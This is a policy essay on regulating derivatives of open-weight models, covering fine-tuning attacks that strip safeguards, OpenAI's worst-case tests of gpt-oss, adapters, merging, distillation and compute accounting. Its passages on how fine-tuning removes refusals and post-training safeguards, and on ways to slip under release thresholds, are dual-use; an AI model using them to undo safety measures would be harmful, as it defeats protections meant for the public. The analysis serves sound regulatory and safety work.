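To study whether fine-tuning can teach a missing ability, researchers need a model that they know lacks it. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, made such models by removing text related to biological threats from the training data, then training models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens. Their strongest filter removed about eight per cent of the documents. The filtered models scored much lower on the dangerous topics than an unfiltered model did, but no lower on unrelated subjects.

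O'Brien and colleagues next tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the filtered models on scientific papers about the removed topics. The models resisted 10,000 training steps on 305 million tokens. Earlier safeguards, which developers add after the main training, usually fail within a few hundred steps. One of them, which scrambles the model's internal processing of harmful subjects, failed quickly even when the researchers fine-tuned on harmless encyclopedia text. The same fine-tuning did not change the filtered models' scores on the dangerous topics.

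This is the best published evidence that a developer can make a model resist later fine-tuning, but the attack was small. It took 17 hours on two chips and used 305 million tokens, about 1/1,800 of the number used in the original training. A modifier could train on 600 times as many tokens and still use less than a third of the base model's training compute.

Filtering also doesn't stop a model from using information that a user supplies. When O'Brien and colleagues gave a filtered model the relevant paper, it answered questions about the paper well. Adding the scrambling method prevented this, but all their defences failed when fine-tuning was combined with supplied text. A tester who only asks questions that the model must answer from memory would therefore overestimate a filtered model's safety.

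OpenAI had less success with a milder version. It filtered hazardous text from the training data of gpt-oss and roughly halved the share of several biology datasets. Wallace and colleagues compared the result with o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model of similar general ability whose biology data had not been halved, and found no substantial difference in biology. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026), a review of the field, concludes that filtering seems to work for whole fields of science but not for niche topics. It leaves open whether filtering works for hacking, where the knowledge attackers need is hard to separate from what defenders need.

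The law should therefore credit a developer for resistance to fine-tuning that a tester has measured, not for filtering its data. Casper and colleagues say that anyone can undo any model's safeguards with enough fine-tuning on enough data, so the most a developer can do is make this expensive.

### OpenAI's worst-case test

Before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI tried to find out how dangerous someone else could make it. Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker who had strong technical skills and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but who could not train a comparable model from scratch. They used OpenAI's own reinforcement-learning methods to make the model as capable as they could in biology and cyberattacks.

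The researchers compared the fine-tuned gpt-oss with o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had judged to be below "High", the level at which it considers an ability seriously dangerous. In biology, High means that a model could give novices meaningful help in creating a known threat. The fine-tuned gpt-oss scored one point higher than o3 on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and lower on the other three. It remained well short of human experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols, even though the researchers had trained it for that task. On tests run with SecureBio, a non-profit, it performed about as well as o3.

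Fine-tuning for cyberattacks barely improved the model's performance. The researchers trained the model on 264 puzzles from hacking competitions, and its score on professional-level puzzles rose so little that chance could explain it. In simulated networks, where a model must carry out many steps in sequence, every model scored zero without hints. Other methods, such as training on a stronger model's successful attempts, never raised scores by more than four percentage points. Wallace and colleagues noticed that most failures happened because the model managed its time badly, mishandled its tools or gave up too soon. These problems had little to do with hacking, and OpenAI had already trained the model extensively in the general skills involved before the experiment.

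OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's safety advisers reviewed the tests and concluded that the model did not reach High in either field. OpenAI then released it. The poor hacking result is reassuring about gpt-oss but is weak evidence about later models, because a base model that manages long tasks well might gain much more from the same 264 puzzles.

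### Testing the derivative or testing the base

The most direct approach is to test each derivative just before B publishes it, because the tester then examines the file the public will download, including any changes B made. But testing every derivative would be expensive. Özcan and colleagues counted more than 200,000 text-generation models on Hugging Face in July 2025, and testing that many would cost $2 billion even at $10,000 each. A student who has adapted a model to Welsh poetry couldn't pay for one test. Most small publishers would stop publishing or ignore the rule.

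The alternative is to test the base before A releases it, as OpenAI did. A treaty can't demand that no modification whatsoever could take the base over the threshold. Given unlimited money, a modifier could retrain any model until almost nothing of the original was left. The treaty therefore needs a budget. Let X be the budget, T the threshold score, and S(X) the highest score that anyone could reach by spending X or less on modifying the base. A may release the base only if

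S(X) < T

The budget should be well below the price of training a comparable model from scratch, because with a larger budget the modifier gains little from A's weights. OpenAI's imagined attacker has a budget within this limit.

The two tests work well together. If A's base has passed with a budget of $1 million, the test was meant to cover a derivative that cost $50,000 to make, so B can publish it without a separate test. A derivative that cost $3 million is outside that range and needs its own test. Spending has to add up along the lineage, for the same reason that compute does. If several people in turn each spend $300,000, the fourth brings the total to $1.2 million, and that version needs a test. B should also lose the exemption if it knows that its derivative is over the threshold.

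Under this scheme, the student publishes freely and only large modifiers have to test. The section on dividing responsibility covers who pays for the tests and who answers for a wrong result.

### A fixed budget in numbers

Suppose the test for the dangerous ability is marked out of 100, the threshold is 60 and the budget is $1 million. A's base model scores 35 as A intends to publish it, and 48 with its refusals removed. The tester fine-tunes it several times, spending more each time. The best score is 51 for $10,000, 54 for $100,000 and 57 for $1 million. No attempt reaches 60, so A may release the model.

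In this example, every tenfold increase in spending adds three points, so taking A's model to 60 would cost about $10 million on the day of release. If fine-tuning gets cheaper by MIRI's factor of about three each year, that cost drops below $1 million a little over two years after release. The model then no longer meets the condition on which A was allowed to publish it, even though the test was accurate at the time and the published files have not changed.

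A tester can allow for this by lowering the pass mark. Spending $1 million three years from now is equivalent to spending $27 million today, which adds about 4.3 points in this example. For the protection to last three years, the model must therefore score below 55.7 in today's test.

| Years after release | Cost of taking A's model to 60 | Score at $1 million that today's test must stay below |
|---|---|---|
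| 0 | $10 million | 60 |
| 1 | $3.3 million | 58.6 |
| 2 | $1.1 million | 57.1 |
| 3 | $370,000 | 55.7 |
| 5 | $41,000 | 52.8 |

A's model scores 57, which is low enough for two years of protection but not for three. Five years would require a score below 52.8, which would block many models that nobody can yet make dangerous for less than $100 million. The drafter has to choose how many years to protect, weighing longer protection against blocking more models.

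The table is also based on the assumption that costs fall smoothly, but the mathematics results suggest that they can fall very suddenly. The $25 method of Akgül and colleagues is about 4,000 times cheaper than the $103,000 project it matched. That comparison favours the $25 method, because the larger sum is an estimate and another team's reinforcement learning on the same base cost only $5,737, for a somewhat lower average of 40.9 per cent. But even a 230-fold saving, the ratio between those two cheaper methods, would cut the cost of taking A's model to 60 from $10 million to about $43,000. None of the pass marks in the table allows for a sudden drop of that size.

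Setting the budget in FLOP instead of dollars would remove the effect of cheaper chips, which is the weakness in SB 1047's $10 million condition. It would not remove the effect of better methods, which MIRI's factor of three measures. Governments can revise the budget every year for new releases. They can also retest old base models and withdraw the exemption for derivatives of any that now fail. That would at least stop people from lawfully publishing ready-made dangerous versions, although the base model would remain available to anyone willing to fine-tune it.

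### When the tester misses something

The legal condition is that no modification within the budget reaches the threshold, but a tester can only show that the modifications it tried did not. Apart from random error, the best score in the test is therefore a lower bound on the true S(X).

Testing with only one fine-tuning method can miss gains that another method would produce, as one model in the mathematics study shows. Mistral-7B, an older base model, averaged 5.6 per cent on the six benchmarks. Standard reinforcement learning, at an estimated cost of $600, left it at 5.5 per cent, so a tester who used only that method would have reported that fine-tuning had no effect. The method of Akgül and colleagues cost $8 and raised the average to 8.9 per cent. Its largest absolute gain on a single benchmark was from 19.9 to 31.7.

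Wallace and colleagues list several ways in which they may have missed abilities in gpt-oss. Their training sets were small and included no examples of previously unknown flaws in real software. The model worked with simple tools, although other researchers have improved results by letting one model delegate tasks to others. Wallace's team also did not restore the hazardous documents that OpenAI had filtered out, which might have taught the model more than reinforcement learning did.

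A supporter of the test can reply that OpenAI used training methods that few attackers have. If a leading laboratory can't reach the threshold with $1 million, most others probably can't either, at least for a while. A treaty could require the tester to use the best methods known at the time, to give the model access to documents and a web browser, and to have a second team repeat the work independently. The lower pass mark also compensates for some of the error. This reply seems to me good enough to deal with ordinary gaps in the tester's skill, but not with the possibility that someone will later invent a better method.

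There is also no accepted testing standard to write into the treaty. Özcan and colleagues observe that one company can, after hardly any evaluation, freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release. A technical body would need to set the testing procedure and update it, because a procedure fixed in the treaty text would be out of date within a year or two.

### The cost of testing

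A million-dollar test is a large expense for a small developer. It would have added almost a fifth to what Epoch AI estimates DeepSeek-V3 cost to train. The same test would add one per cent to the cost of training a base model with 10^26 FLOP, which is about $100 million at MIRI's rough price. The million dollars covers testing for only one dangerous ability, so a treaty that also covered cyberattacks would need further runs.

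Expert labour adds to the cost of computing. For one of its biology tests, OpenAI had experts with doctorates write laboratory protocols that weren't available online, and recruited 12 more to provide a human score for comparison. An international body could build such tests once and use them for every model, as long as the questions stayed secret.

Testing in stages would cost considerably less. If a $10,000 run takes the model over the threshold, the tester can stop, because the model has already failed. If a model is still far below the threshold after $100,000, and each increase in spending has added only a point or two, spending the full $1 million is probably unnecessary. Only models between these two cases need the complete test. The attack on the filtered models took only 34 chip-hours, so a university could run a first screening.

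### False alarms

A harmless model can also score above the threshold. Most tests of dangerous biology use questions about related but safe knowledge, because nobody wants to publish the dangerous material, and a model can do well on them without having the knowledge they are meant to measure. On the standard multiple-choice test that O'Brien and colleagues started from, always choosing the longest of the four answers scores 46 per cent, against 25 per cent for guessing. They had to discard the questions that other models could answer from the answer choices alone.

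Fine-tuning makes this worse. In another experiment, O'Brien and colleagues trained their filtered models on deliberately false biology, hoping to make them even more resistant, but the scores often went up. False statements can't have taught the models correct facts, so the researchers suspect that the biological vocabulary helped them exploit patterns in the test. A tester who saw only the higher score would have reported that the model had become more dangerous.

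Testers can guard against this by using questions that were not used in training, adding practical tasks that a model can't pass by elimination, and fine-tuning a second copy on false or irrelevant text as a control. If the control improves as much as the first copy, the gain is not evidence of a dangerous ability. OpenAI took some of these precautions. It kept the professional hacking puzzles out of the training set and blocked websites that contained solutions.

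Random error is harder to remove. Some of OpenAI's results were uncertain by several percentage points, as much as the gap between A's 57 and the threshold of 60. If the treaty compares the top of the uncertainty range with the threshold, as it could for compute, it will block some models that are below the threshold. I would accept that, because a dangerous model that passes is public for good, while a wrongly blocked developer can improve the measurement and publish three months later. The delay is still a loss, especially for a small company whose model may be obsolete by then.

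Developers are also likely to complain that blocking their model is pointless because an equally capable one is already public. OpenAI gave weight to this argument when it released gpt-oss, noting that another open model scored at or near the same level on most biology tests. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that a series of releases, each only slightly better than the last, could bring open models to a High level without any single step looking significant. A ban that exempted models already matched by a public one would have the same flaw as the American export rule's moving limit.

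## Adapters and merged models

The tests in the previous section require a complete model. An adapter is only part of one, so B could publish everything that makes its derivative dangerous without publishing a working model. Merging is a bigger problem for compute thresholds, because it can make a model much more capable while adding almost no training compute.

### How a low-rank adapter works

Most of a language model's weights sit in large grids of numbers called matrices, and full fine-tuning can change every number in them. The most common kind of adapter, LoRA (short for low-rank adaptation), leaves the original matrix W alone. It adds a correction, which is the product of two thin matrices, P and Q:

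W′ = W + PQ

Suppose W has 8,192 rows and 8,192 columns, or about 67.1 million numbers. At a "rank" of 16, P has 8,192 rows and 16 columns, and Q has 16 rows and 8,192 columns. Their product is the same size as W, but the adapter stores only P and Q, which together contain 2 × 8,192 × 16 = 262,144 numbers, or 0.39 per cent as many as W. This makes the correction less flexible, since each of its rows has to be a mixture of the 16 rows of Q.

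This restriction doesn't always make an adapter less effective than full fine-tuning, so a regulator can't assume that a small file makes a small difference. In *Evolutionary Optimization of Model Merging Recipes*, Akiba, Shing and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned three models of seven billion parameters on 1,069 mathematics problems in Japanese, once with LoRA and once in full. LoRA gave the higher score for all three. The model that gained most rose from 18.4 per cent to 43.2 with LoRA, and to 33.6 with full fine-tuning. Full fine-tuning may work badly with so few examples, so the result doesn't show that adapters are better in general.

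An adapter with a small file can still take a lot of compute to train, because every training token has to pass through the whole base model. The 6ND formula counts six operations per parameter for each token, and LoRA saves only about two of them, those used to calculate changes to the base model's own weights. Training an adapter therefore takes roughly 4ND operations, where N is the number of parameters in the base model and D is the number of training tokens. If a developer trained an adapter with 0.39 per cent as many parameters as the base model and mistakenly used the adapter's size as N in 6ND, it would report about 1/170 of the true figure.

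### An adapter published without its base

Suppose A's base scores 48 with its refusals removed, as in the earlier example, and the threshold is 60. B trains an adapter that raises the base's score to 63 and publishes only the adapter. B can again argue that this file is not a model. A model above the threshold exists only once someone else loads the adapter and A's base together, and that person publishes nothing. The two files may also be hosted in different countries. Casper and colleagues note that open models are often modified and redistributed many times across jurisdictions, which makes it harder to determine who is accountable.

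One answer is to regulate only the combined model. B would break the ban by uploading a complete model with the adapter built in, but not by uploading the adapter alone. This rule is easy to state, and nobody is responsible for what strangers assemble. It is also very easy to avoid, because anyone can add PQ to W in a few minutes on an ordinary server.

The law could instead treat the adapter as the combined model, so that publishing B's file counts as publishing A's base with the correction applied. Splitting a model into two files would then not help B avoid the ban. But this rule would be too broad for bases that are already above the threshold, such as those published before the ban. A student who published a Welsh poetry adapter for one of them would be publishing a banned model, even though the adapter added nothing dangerous.

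A narrower rule would ban only adapters that take their base model over the threshold. It would stop B and not affect the student, but it would miss an adapter that raises an old base from 62 to 75, because that base was already over the threshold.

| What someone publishes | Only the combination counts | Adapter counts as the combined model | Ban on adapters that take the base over |
|---|---|---|---|
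| Adapter taking a base from 48 to 63 | Allowed | Banned | Banned |
| Poetry adapter for an old base at 62 | Allowed | Banned | Allowed |
| Adapter taking an old base from 62 to 75 | Allowed | Banned | Allowed |

The narrower rule is the best starting point, provided it also covers adapters that make a base model above the threshold noticeably more dangerous. Under a compute threshold, the equivalent extension would cover any adapter whose training exceeds the minimum run size suggested earlier.

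The drafter also has to specify which base model counts. An adapter fits any model whose matrices have the same shape, including other fine-tuned versions of the base. B's adapter might score 57 with A's model and 63 with a version that C published last week. B can't test every model the adapter fits, so it would be reasonable to judge B on the base it trained the adapter with, any other base it recommends in its instructions, and any combination it knows to be over the threshold.

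The definition should not depend on low rank either. B could fine-tune all of A's model, subtract A's weights from the result and publish the difference. That file would be as large as the model but, like a low-rank adapter, useless without it. A definition covering any file of weights, or of changes to weights, that users combine with a model would include both.

### How merging works

The simplest way to merge two models is to average them weight by weight. If θ₁ and θ₂ stand for all the weights of the two parents,

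θ_new = λθ₁ + (1 − λ)θ₂

where λ, a number between 0 and 1, sets the first parent's share.

Suppose a weight is 0.50 in the base model, 0.58 in a version fine-tuned for mathematics and 0.46 in a version fine-tuned for Japanese. Averaging the two fine-tuned versions equally gives 0.52, which is only a quarter of the way from the base to the mathematics version. Task arithmetic instead subtracts the base from each version to get its "task vector", which for this weight is +0.08 for mathematics and −0.04 for Japanese. The person merging the models multiplies each task vector by a chosen factor and adds the results to the base. With both factors set to 1, the new weight is 0.54.

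The two changes still partly cancel out. A method called TIES-Merging discards the smallest changes, picks the overall direction of change for each weight, and averages only the changes that agree with it. Here it would keep +0.08 and drop −0.04, for a weight of 0.58. Another method, DARE, drops changes at random and enlarges the rest to compensate, multiplying them by ten if it drops 90 per cent. This can work because many of the changes from fine-tuning are redundant.

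Parents nearly always share a base. Song and Zheng (2026), in *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models*, a survey by two researchers at the Chinese company Tencent, explain why. The units inside a layer can be in any order without affecting the model's answers, so two models trained separately will probably keep the same feature in different places. Averaging them mixes unrelated numbers. Fine-tuned versions of one base keep its order, and they also stay close together, which limits the damage:

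loss of the average − average of the two losses ≤ (L/8) × ‖θ₁ − θ₂‖²

The loss is the model's error, L is a limit on how sharply the loss curves, and ‖θ₁ − θ₂‖ is the distance between the two sets of weights. If the parent models are half as far apart, the worst possible damage is a quarter as large. The formula doesn't predict whether a merge will improve anything.

Some people also stack layers from different models, a technique known as frankenmerging. It leaves the weights in each layer unchanged and doesn't require the models to share a base, but the merged model often produces nonsense.

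### What merged models have gained

Choosing the factors by hand involves a lot of guesswork, so Akiba and colleagues at Sakana AI in Tokyo automated it. They started with three fine-tuned versions of Mistral-7B, one for Japanese and two for mathematics in English. An evolutionary algorithm generated a recipe, built the merged model, measured its score on the 1,069 Japanese problems, and used the results to generate better recipes. After 1,000 trials, they tested the best model on 250 problems that the search had not used.

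| Model | Score on Japanese mathematics, per cent |
|---|---|
| Japanese parent | 9.6 |
| Two mathematics parents | 18.4 and 30.0 |
| TIES merge, common settings | 4.4 |
| DARE and TIES merge, common settings | 35.2 |
| Stacked layers, common settings | 0.0 |
| Best fine-tuned parent | 43.2 |
| Searched merge of weights | 52.0 |
| Searched merge of weights, then of layers | 55.2 |

The weight merge found by search beat its best parent by 22 points and slightly outscored OpenAI's commercial model GPT-3.5, which got 50.4. It also did better than its parents on a general test of Japanese. The search doesn't seem to need an expert to choose the parents, since the result still scored 40.8 when Akiba and colleagues added eight irrelevant models to the pool.

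The scoring makes the gain look more surprising than it is. An answer counted only if the model reasoned in Japanese, so a mathematics parent that solved a problem in English got no credit. Much of the improvement may have come from combining two abilities that the parents already had separately. That is still worrying for a release threshold. OpenAI's gpt-oss failed many hacking tests because it managed long tasks badly, and merging it with a sibling that manages them well might fix that weakness.

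These were small models from several years ago, but merging is no longer limited to hobbyists. According to Song and Zheng, Moonshot used it in Kimi k1.5 to transfer one model's long reasoning to a faster model. They also report that larger models seem to merge better, although nobody has fully explained why.

A tester who only fine-tunes the base could therefore underestimate what other people can do with it. In the Sakana experiment, fine-tuning reached 43.2 per cent and merging reached 52.0 per cent using the same 1,069 problems. The test of a base model should include merges with its other published versions. It can't include versions that don't exist yet, but the rule that spending adds up along the lineage helps with those. If B spent $600,000 on one derivative and C spent $500,000 on another, a merge of the two is over the $1 million budget and needs its own test, even if D made it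 for a few hundred dollars.

### Where merging fails

Most merges do much worse than Sakana's. *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models* (2025) covers four model families, twelve fine-tuned versions of each base model, and sixteen benchmarks. Only task arithmetic reliably produced a model better than the base and every parent. TIES and several more sophisticated methods gave no gain, and lowered performance when not tuned properly.

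Some combinations of models collapse whichever merging method is used. In research that Song and Zheng review, collapse correlated with differences in how the parent models represent information internally, and very little with conflicts between their weights. An inspector therefore could not reliably predict whether a merge will work by comparing the two models' weights. Signs that predict success with one method often fail to predict it with another.

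A merged model's scores can also be misleading. Song and Zheng describe work in which many reported gains shrank or disappeared when a single task required several of the parent models' skills. Serious misuse would often require combining skills in this way. Testing biological knowledge and laboratory planning separately might therefore make a merged model look more dangerous than it is, so the test should include problems that need both.

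None of this justifies a general exemption for merges of lawful parents, because D doesn't have to publish an average merge. Akiba and colleagues kept only one of their 1,000 trials, and a modifier looking for a dangerous ability could select a merge the same way.

### Whether a merge is a "training run"

MIRI's draft treaty limits training runs, so D might argue that it never did one. Scher and colleagues define a training run as any computational process that optimises an AI's parameters "using gradient-based or other search/learning methods". Their examples include large-scale searches over training settings (hyperparameters) that update the parameters.

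A plain average is probably outside this definition, because averaging doesn't involve searching for a better result. D chooses equal shares, and the computer adds each pair of corresponding weights and divides by two.

Sakana's search probably falls within it. D could object that the algorithm optimised only the recipe. In the version that scored 52.0, the recipe was six numbers, two settings for each of three parents, and these determined the weights. But each recipe produces a different set of weights and the algorithm selects among them by performance, so it is searching over weights, even if it explores only a tiny fraction of the possibilities.

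The definition may even cover a search over ways of stacking layers, although the weights in each layer stay the same. Scher and colleagues describe parameters as "specifications of the propagation of information through a neural network", with weights and biases as examples. The order in which information passes through the layers fits that description quite well.

There are cases in between. One popular method goes through a list of fine-tuned versions and keeps each in the average only if it improves the score on a test. With 200 candidates this amounts to a search, though with two it hardly does. D could also reach the same weights by trying 1,000 recipes or by guessing the right one on the first try. An inspector who had only the finished file couldn't tell whether a training run had produced it.

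Whether the merge is a training run matters very little for MIRI's limits, because it stays below them either way unless the treaty also counts the training of the parents. If each problem and its answer take 500 tokens, Sakana's search processed about 530 million tokens. For a model with seven billion parameters, that takes roughly 7.5 × 10^18 operations, less than a thousandth of the amount at which a run needs approval. The same search on A's model of 100 billion parameters would take about 10^20 operations, or one per cent of that amount.

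D could also publish no weights and instead name three public models and list the six settings, so that readers could build a very similar model themselves. An exact copy would also need the random choices that DARE made. A ban on publishing such a list would be hard to defend where the law protects free speech, and it would apply to scientific papers, including Sakana's own, which shows the settings in a chart. It seems better to leave written recipes outside the ban. A program that downloads the parents and builds the model automatically is a less clear case, because its users get the finished weights with one click.

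### Counting a shared base once

Suppose the threshold is 10^25 FLOP and A's base model took 8 × 10^24 FLOP to train. B and C each fine-tune it with another 5 × 10^23, so each of their models has a cumulative total of 8.5 × 10^24. D then merges their two models.

If D adds the two totals, the merged model comes to 1.7 × 10^25 and is well over the threshold. But this counts A's run twice. Counting each run once gives

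8 × 10^24 + 5 × 10^23 + 5 × 10^23 = 9 × 10^24

which is below it. The whole legal result depends on whether the treaty tells D to add up the parents or the training runs.

Adding the parents' counts together leads to absurd results. If D averaged A's model with an identical copy of itself, the count would double to 1.6 × 10^25 but the weights would not change. Developers sometimes average a fine-tuned model with its own base to recover general abilities that fine-tuning has weakened. If D did this with B's model, the count would be 1.65 × 10^25, although D would only have moved the weights back towards a model that is lawfully public.

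The treaty should therefore require D to add up the training runs, counting each one once. This also works when the parent models share more than a base model. If B and C had both started from an intermediate version of A's model, the run that produced that version would also count only once.

Even this count can overstate what a merged model has learned. If D merged five fine-tuned versions of the same size instead of two, the total would be 1.05 × 10^25, which is over the threshold. But the five might be near-duplicates that one developer trained on the same examples with slightly different settings, since merging such versions is a common way to make a model more reliable. Counting only the largest parent would open a bigger gap. If B and C had each used 1.5 × 10^24 for fine-tuning, each would be at 9.5 × 10^24, and D could merge them without raising the total. Counting both gives 1.1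 × 10^25. Versions that D tried and left out should not count, because their weights are not in the merged model.

The arithmetic is simple if everybody keeps records, but the public records for Sakana's merge are incomplete. The Japanese parent descends from a version of Mistral-7B that its developer trained on another 100 billion tokens of Japanese text, which took about 4.2 × 10^21 FLOP by the 6ND formula. The publishers of the two mathematics parents never released their training data, so outsiders can't do the same calculation for them. D also has to know that all three parents share a base before it can count that base only once, and tracing several parents is harder than tracing one.

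### Quantised copies and bundled software

Some derivatives, such as quantised models, involve no training or merging. Quantising a model stores each weight less precisely, for instance in 4 bits instead of 16, which cuts the memory needed to about a quarter. According to the law firm Pillsbury (2024), the term "covered model derivative" in California's vetoed SB 1047 included unmodified copies, copies with post-training modifications unrelated to fine-tuning, fine-tuned models, and copies combined with other software. Quantised copies and most merges fit the wording on modifications unrelated to fine-tuning, so the bill did not need to name quantisation.

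A quantised copy keeps the cumulative compute of its original, but its capability score may fall slightly. Suppose a banned model scores 61 and its quantised copy scores 59. If the law relied on that score alone, a publisher could reduce the precision until the model just passed, and someone else could recover the lost points with a little fine-tuning. The copy should stay banned unless it passes the full test, including the attempts to modify it.

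SB 1047's wording on software would stop someone from hiding a banned model inside an app, and it would also cover a banned base model packaged with an adapter. But like the bill's fine-tuning provision, it does not help when the base model starts below the threshold.

Software can also make a model more capable without changing its weights, for example by giving it a web browser or splitting a long job into steps. The SB 1047 wording applies only if a copy of the model comes with the software. This limit is sensible for a ban on releasing weights, because the same program may work with hundreds of models, and testers can supply similar tools when they test the base model. Scher and colleagues similarly exclude methods that do not change a trained model's parameters, such as prompting, from their definition of methods for creating frontier models.

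## Distilled models

Distillation requires only the teacher model's outputs, whereas merging requires the weights of both models. A ban on open release would still let companies train models far above the threshold and sell access to them. Anyone with an account could then use a closed model's outputs to train a smaller model and publish it.

### Learning from probabilities or from text

A language model generates text by assigning every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, then choosing one. Suppose a teacher model is given "The reaction was" and assigns 60 per cent to "slow", 30 per cent to "fast" and 10 per cent to "violent", then chooses "slow".

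A student that trains on the teacher's text sees only the word "slow". This is ordinary training, except that a model wrote the examples. A student that trains on the teacher's probabilities gets all three numbers, and training adjusts its weights to reduce

loss = −Σ p(a) log q(a)

where the sum runs over every token a in the vocabulary, p(a) is the teacher's probability for that token and q(a) is the student's. The loss is lowest when the two sets of probabilities match. To learn the same proportions from text, the student would have to read many continuations of the same three words. But anyone who wants the full probabilities normally needs the teacher's weights, because companies that sell access to closed models mostly return text.

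In "on-policy" distillation, the student writes the answers it trains on, and the teacher gives its own probabilities for each token. *Reasoning Compression with Mixed-Policy Distillation* (2026) explains that a student trained only on its teacher's answers gets no practice in recovering from its own mistakes, so errors build up over a long solution.

None of these methods copies weights, and the teacher and student can have completely different architectures. DeepSeek published several students of R1. According to the review *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026), they include four built on Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, and one built on Meta's Llama 3.1. DeepSeek fine-tuned the Qwen students on about 800,000 examples selected with R1. The weights of the 32-billion-parameter student are a modified copy of Qwen's, and none of them come from R1.

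A law that counts only modified copies as derivatives, as SB 1047 does in defining "covered model derivative", would treat that student model as a derivative of Alibaba's model but not of DeepSeek's teacher model. If DeepSeek had trained the student from scratch, the law would treat it as a new model rather than a derivative.

### How close students come to their teachers

*Making Small Language Models Efficient Reasoners* (2025) tested models distilled from R1 alongside Qwen models trained on s1K, a set of only about 1,000 worked solutions. MATH is a set of competition problems easier than AIME's.

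| Student's parameters | MATH, s1K | MATH, R1's examples | AIME, s1K | AIME, R1's examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 42.6% | 81.8% | 6.7% | 40.0% |
| 7 billion | 74.0% | 88.2% | 10.0% | 36.7% |
| 14 billion | 79.4% | 90.4% | 23.3% | 58.6% |
| 32 billion | 87.0% | 91.4% | 36.7% | 83.3% |

The AIME scores are rough, because the test has about 30 problems, each worth more than three points. That probably explains why the seven-billion-parameter student scored below the smallest one. The two groups may also have started from different versions of Qwen. Even so, a thousand examples took the largest student most of the way on MATH and less than half the way on AIME. Its 83.3 per cent with R1's examples is in the same range as the 77.9 per cent that DeepSeek reported for the related model R1-Zero, though the two teams tested differently.

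The distillation itself took very little compute. If R1's examples averaged 5,000 tokens, one pass through all 800,000 would take the 32-billion-parameter student about 7.7 × 10^20 operations, which would cost less than $1,000 at MIRI's rough price for compute. MIRI estimates that training R1 took about 4 × 10^24 operations, some 5,000 times as many. Alibaba used far more compute to train the Qwen base model than the distillation took, and a cumulative count would include it.

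DeepSeek also tried large-scale reinforcement learning directly on a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters, without distillation. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that the distilled student did significantly better on every benchmark. DeepSeek concluded that distillation is economical and effective, but that surpassing existing models may still require stronger base models and more reinforcement learning.

The most systematic study of what students gain from their teachers is *Distillation Scaling Laws* (Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues, 2025), by a team mostly at Apple. The researchers trained teachers and students with 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters on up to 512 billion tokens, with the students learning from the teachers' probabilities. They fitted a formula to predict a student's loss, which is its error in predicting ordinary text. The teacher's size and training data affected the student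 only through the teacher's own loss. Better teachers produced better students up to a point, beyond which the student could no longer imitate the teacher well and did worse. Some students outperformed their teachers.

Busbridge and colleagues also found that a student trained in the ordinary way always catches up with a distilled one if it gets enough data or compute. Distillation saves compute only below a limit that rises with the student's size, and only if the teacher already exists or has other uses. When they counted the compute used to train the teacher as well, ordinary training always gave the better result. The models were small, and predicting text is very different from designing an experiment or breaking into a network, so the exact formula is a poor guide to how dangerous a model is.

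Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in the matter, believes that distillation can bring Chinese developers within a few months of the best American models but not level with them. That lag matters a great deal to a competitor. But a release threshold is fixed, so if the teacher models keep improving, the distilled models will cross it a few months after their teachers.

### Adding the teacher to the compute count

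Suppose company E trains a closed teacher with 10^26 FLOP. Company F trains a student with 7 × 10^24 and wants to publish it under a ban with a threshold of 10^25. The teacher uses 200 billion parameters on each token and writes 10 billion tokens for F. At two operations per parameter for each token, writing the examples takes

2 × (200 × 10^9) × (10 × 10^9) = 4 × 10^21

F's total rises from 7 × 10^24 to 7.004 × 10^24, which makes no practical difference. The European Commission's method would include this addition because it counts privately generated training data.

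Training on probabilities can make a large difference. In a simplified version of the formula that Busbridge and colleagues use,

total ≈ 6N_S D_S + 2N_T D_S + 6N_T D_T

N_S and N_T are the parameter counts of the student and teacher, and D_S and D_T are the numbers of tokens they are trained on. From left to right, the three terms are the compute for training the student, scoring the student's tokens with the teacher, and training the teacher. The study includes or drops the two teacher terms depending on who has to supply that compute.

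If F's student has 100 billion parameters, 7 × 10^24 FLOP is enough to train it on about 11.7 trillion tokens. Scoring all of them with the teacher takes another 4.7 × 10^24 FLOP.

| What counts towards F's total | Total FLOP | Threshold of 10^25 |
|---|---|---|
| The student's training | 7 × 10^24 | Under |
| Also writing 10 billion tokens | 7.004 × 10^24 | Under |
| Also scoring all 11.7 trillion tokens instead | 1.17 × 10^25 | Over |
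| Student's training, writing, and the teacher's own training | 1.07 × 10^26 | Over |

The simplest rule is to count only the student's training. F has all the records, and an inspector can check them without E's help. But this rule can rank projects in the wrong order, as *Graph-Conditioned On-Policy Agent Distillation from Off-the-Shelf Teachers* (2026) shows. It compared two ways of training a student with 1.7 billion parameters to carry out tasks in ScienceWorld, a simulated science laboratory. With an existing teacher, the student succeeded at 46.18 per cent of tasks and the whole project took about 281 chip-hours. With a teacher trained for the job, the student succeeded at 38.70 per cent and the whole project took about 1,217 chip-hours. Counting only the student's training gives 69 chip-hours for the first project and 47 for the second.

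Researchers have no common convention for counting the teacher's compute when they report what it took to train a distilled model. *Fast and Effective On-policy Distillation from Reasoning Prefixes* (2026) includes the teacher's scoring in its estimate of training FLOP. *How Should Teachers Be Prepared?* (2026) reports 16 to 37 chip-hours for its selected students and leaves out the work of preparing the teacher. Two honest developers could therefore report very different figures for the same student.

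It is better to include the writing and scoring, because somebody did that computation to make this particular student. The treaty would also have to cover stored probabilities that several developers use. Each developer should count all the work of producing them, because if ten developers each counted a tenth, F's total would fall from 1.17 × 10^25 to about 7.5 × 10^24, which is below the threshold.

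The argument for adding the teacher's training compute to the student's is that a compute threshold is meant to stand in for capability. F's student may be much more capable than a model trained with 7 × 10^24 operations would normally be, because it learned from one trained with 10^26. The results of Busbridge and colleagues support this to some extent, since distillation saves compute only when the teacher's training compute is left out. E could also train a teacher purely to produce a strong student just under the threshold, and publish only the student.

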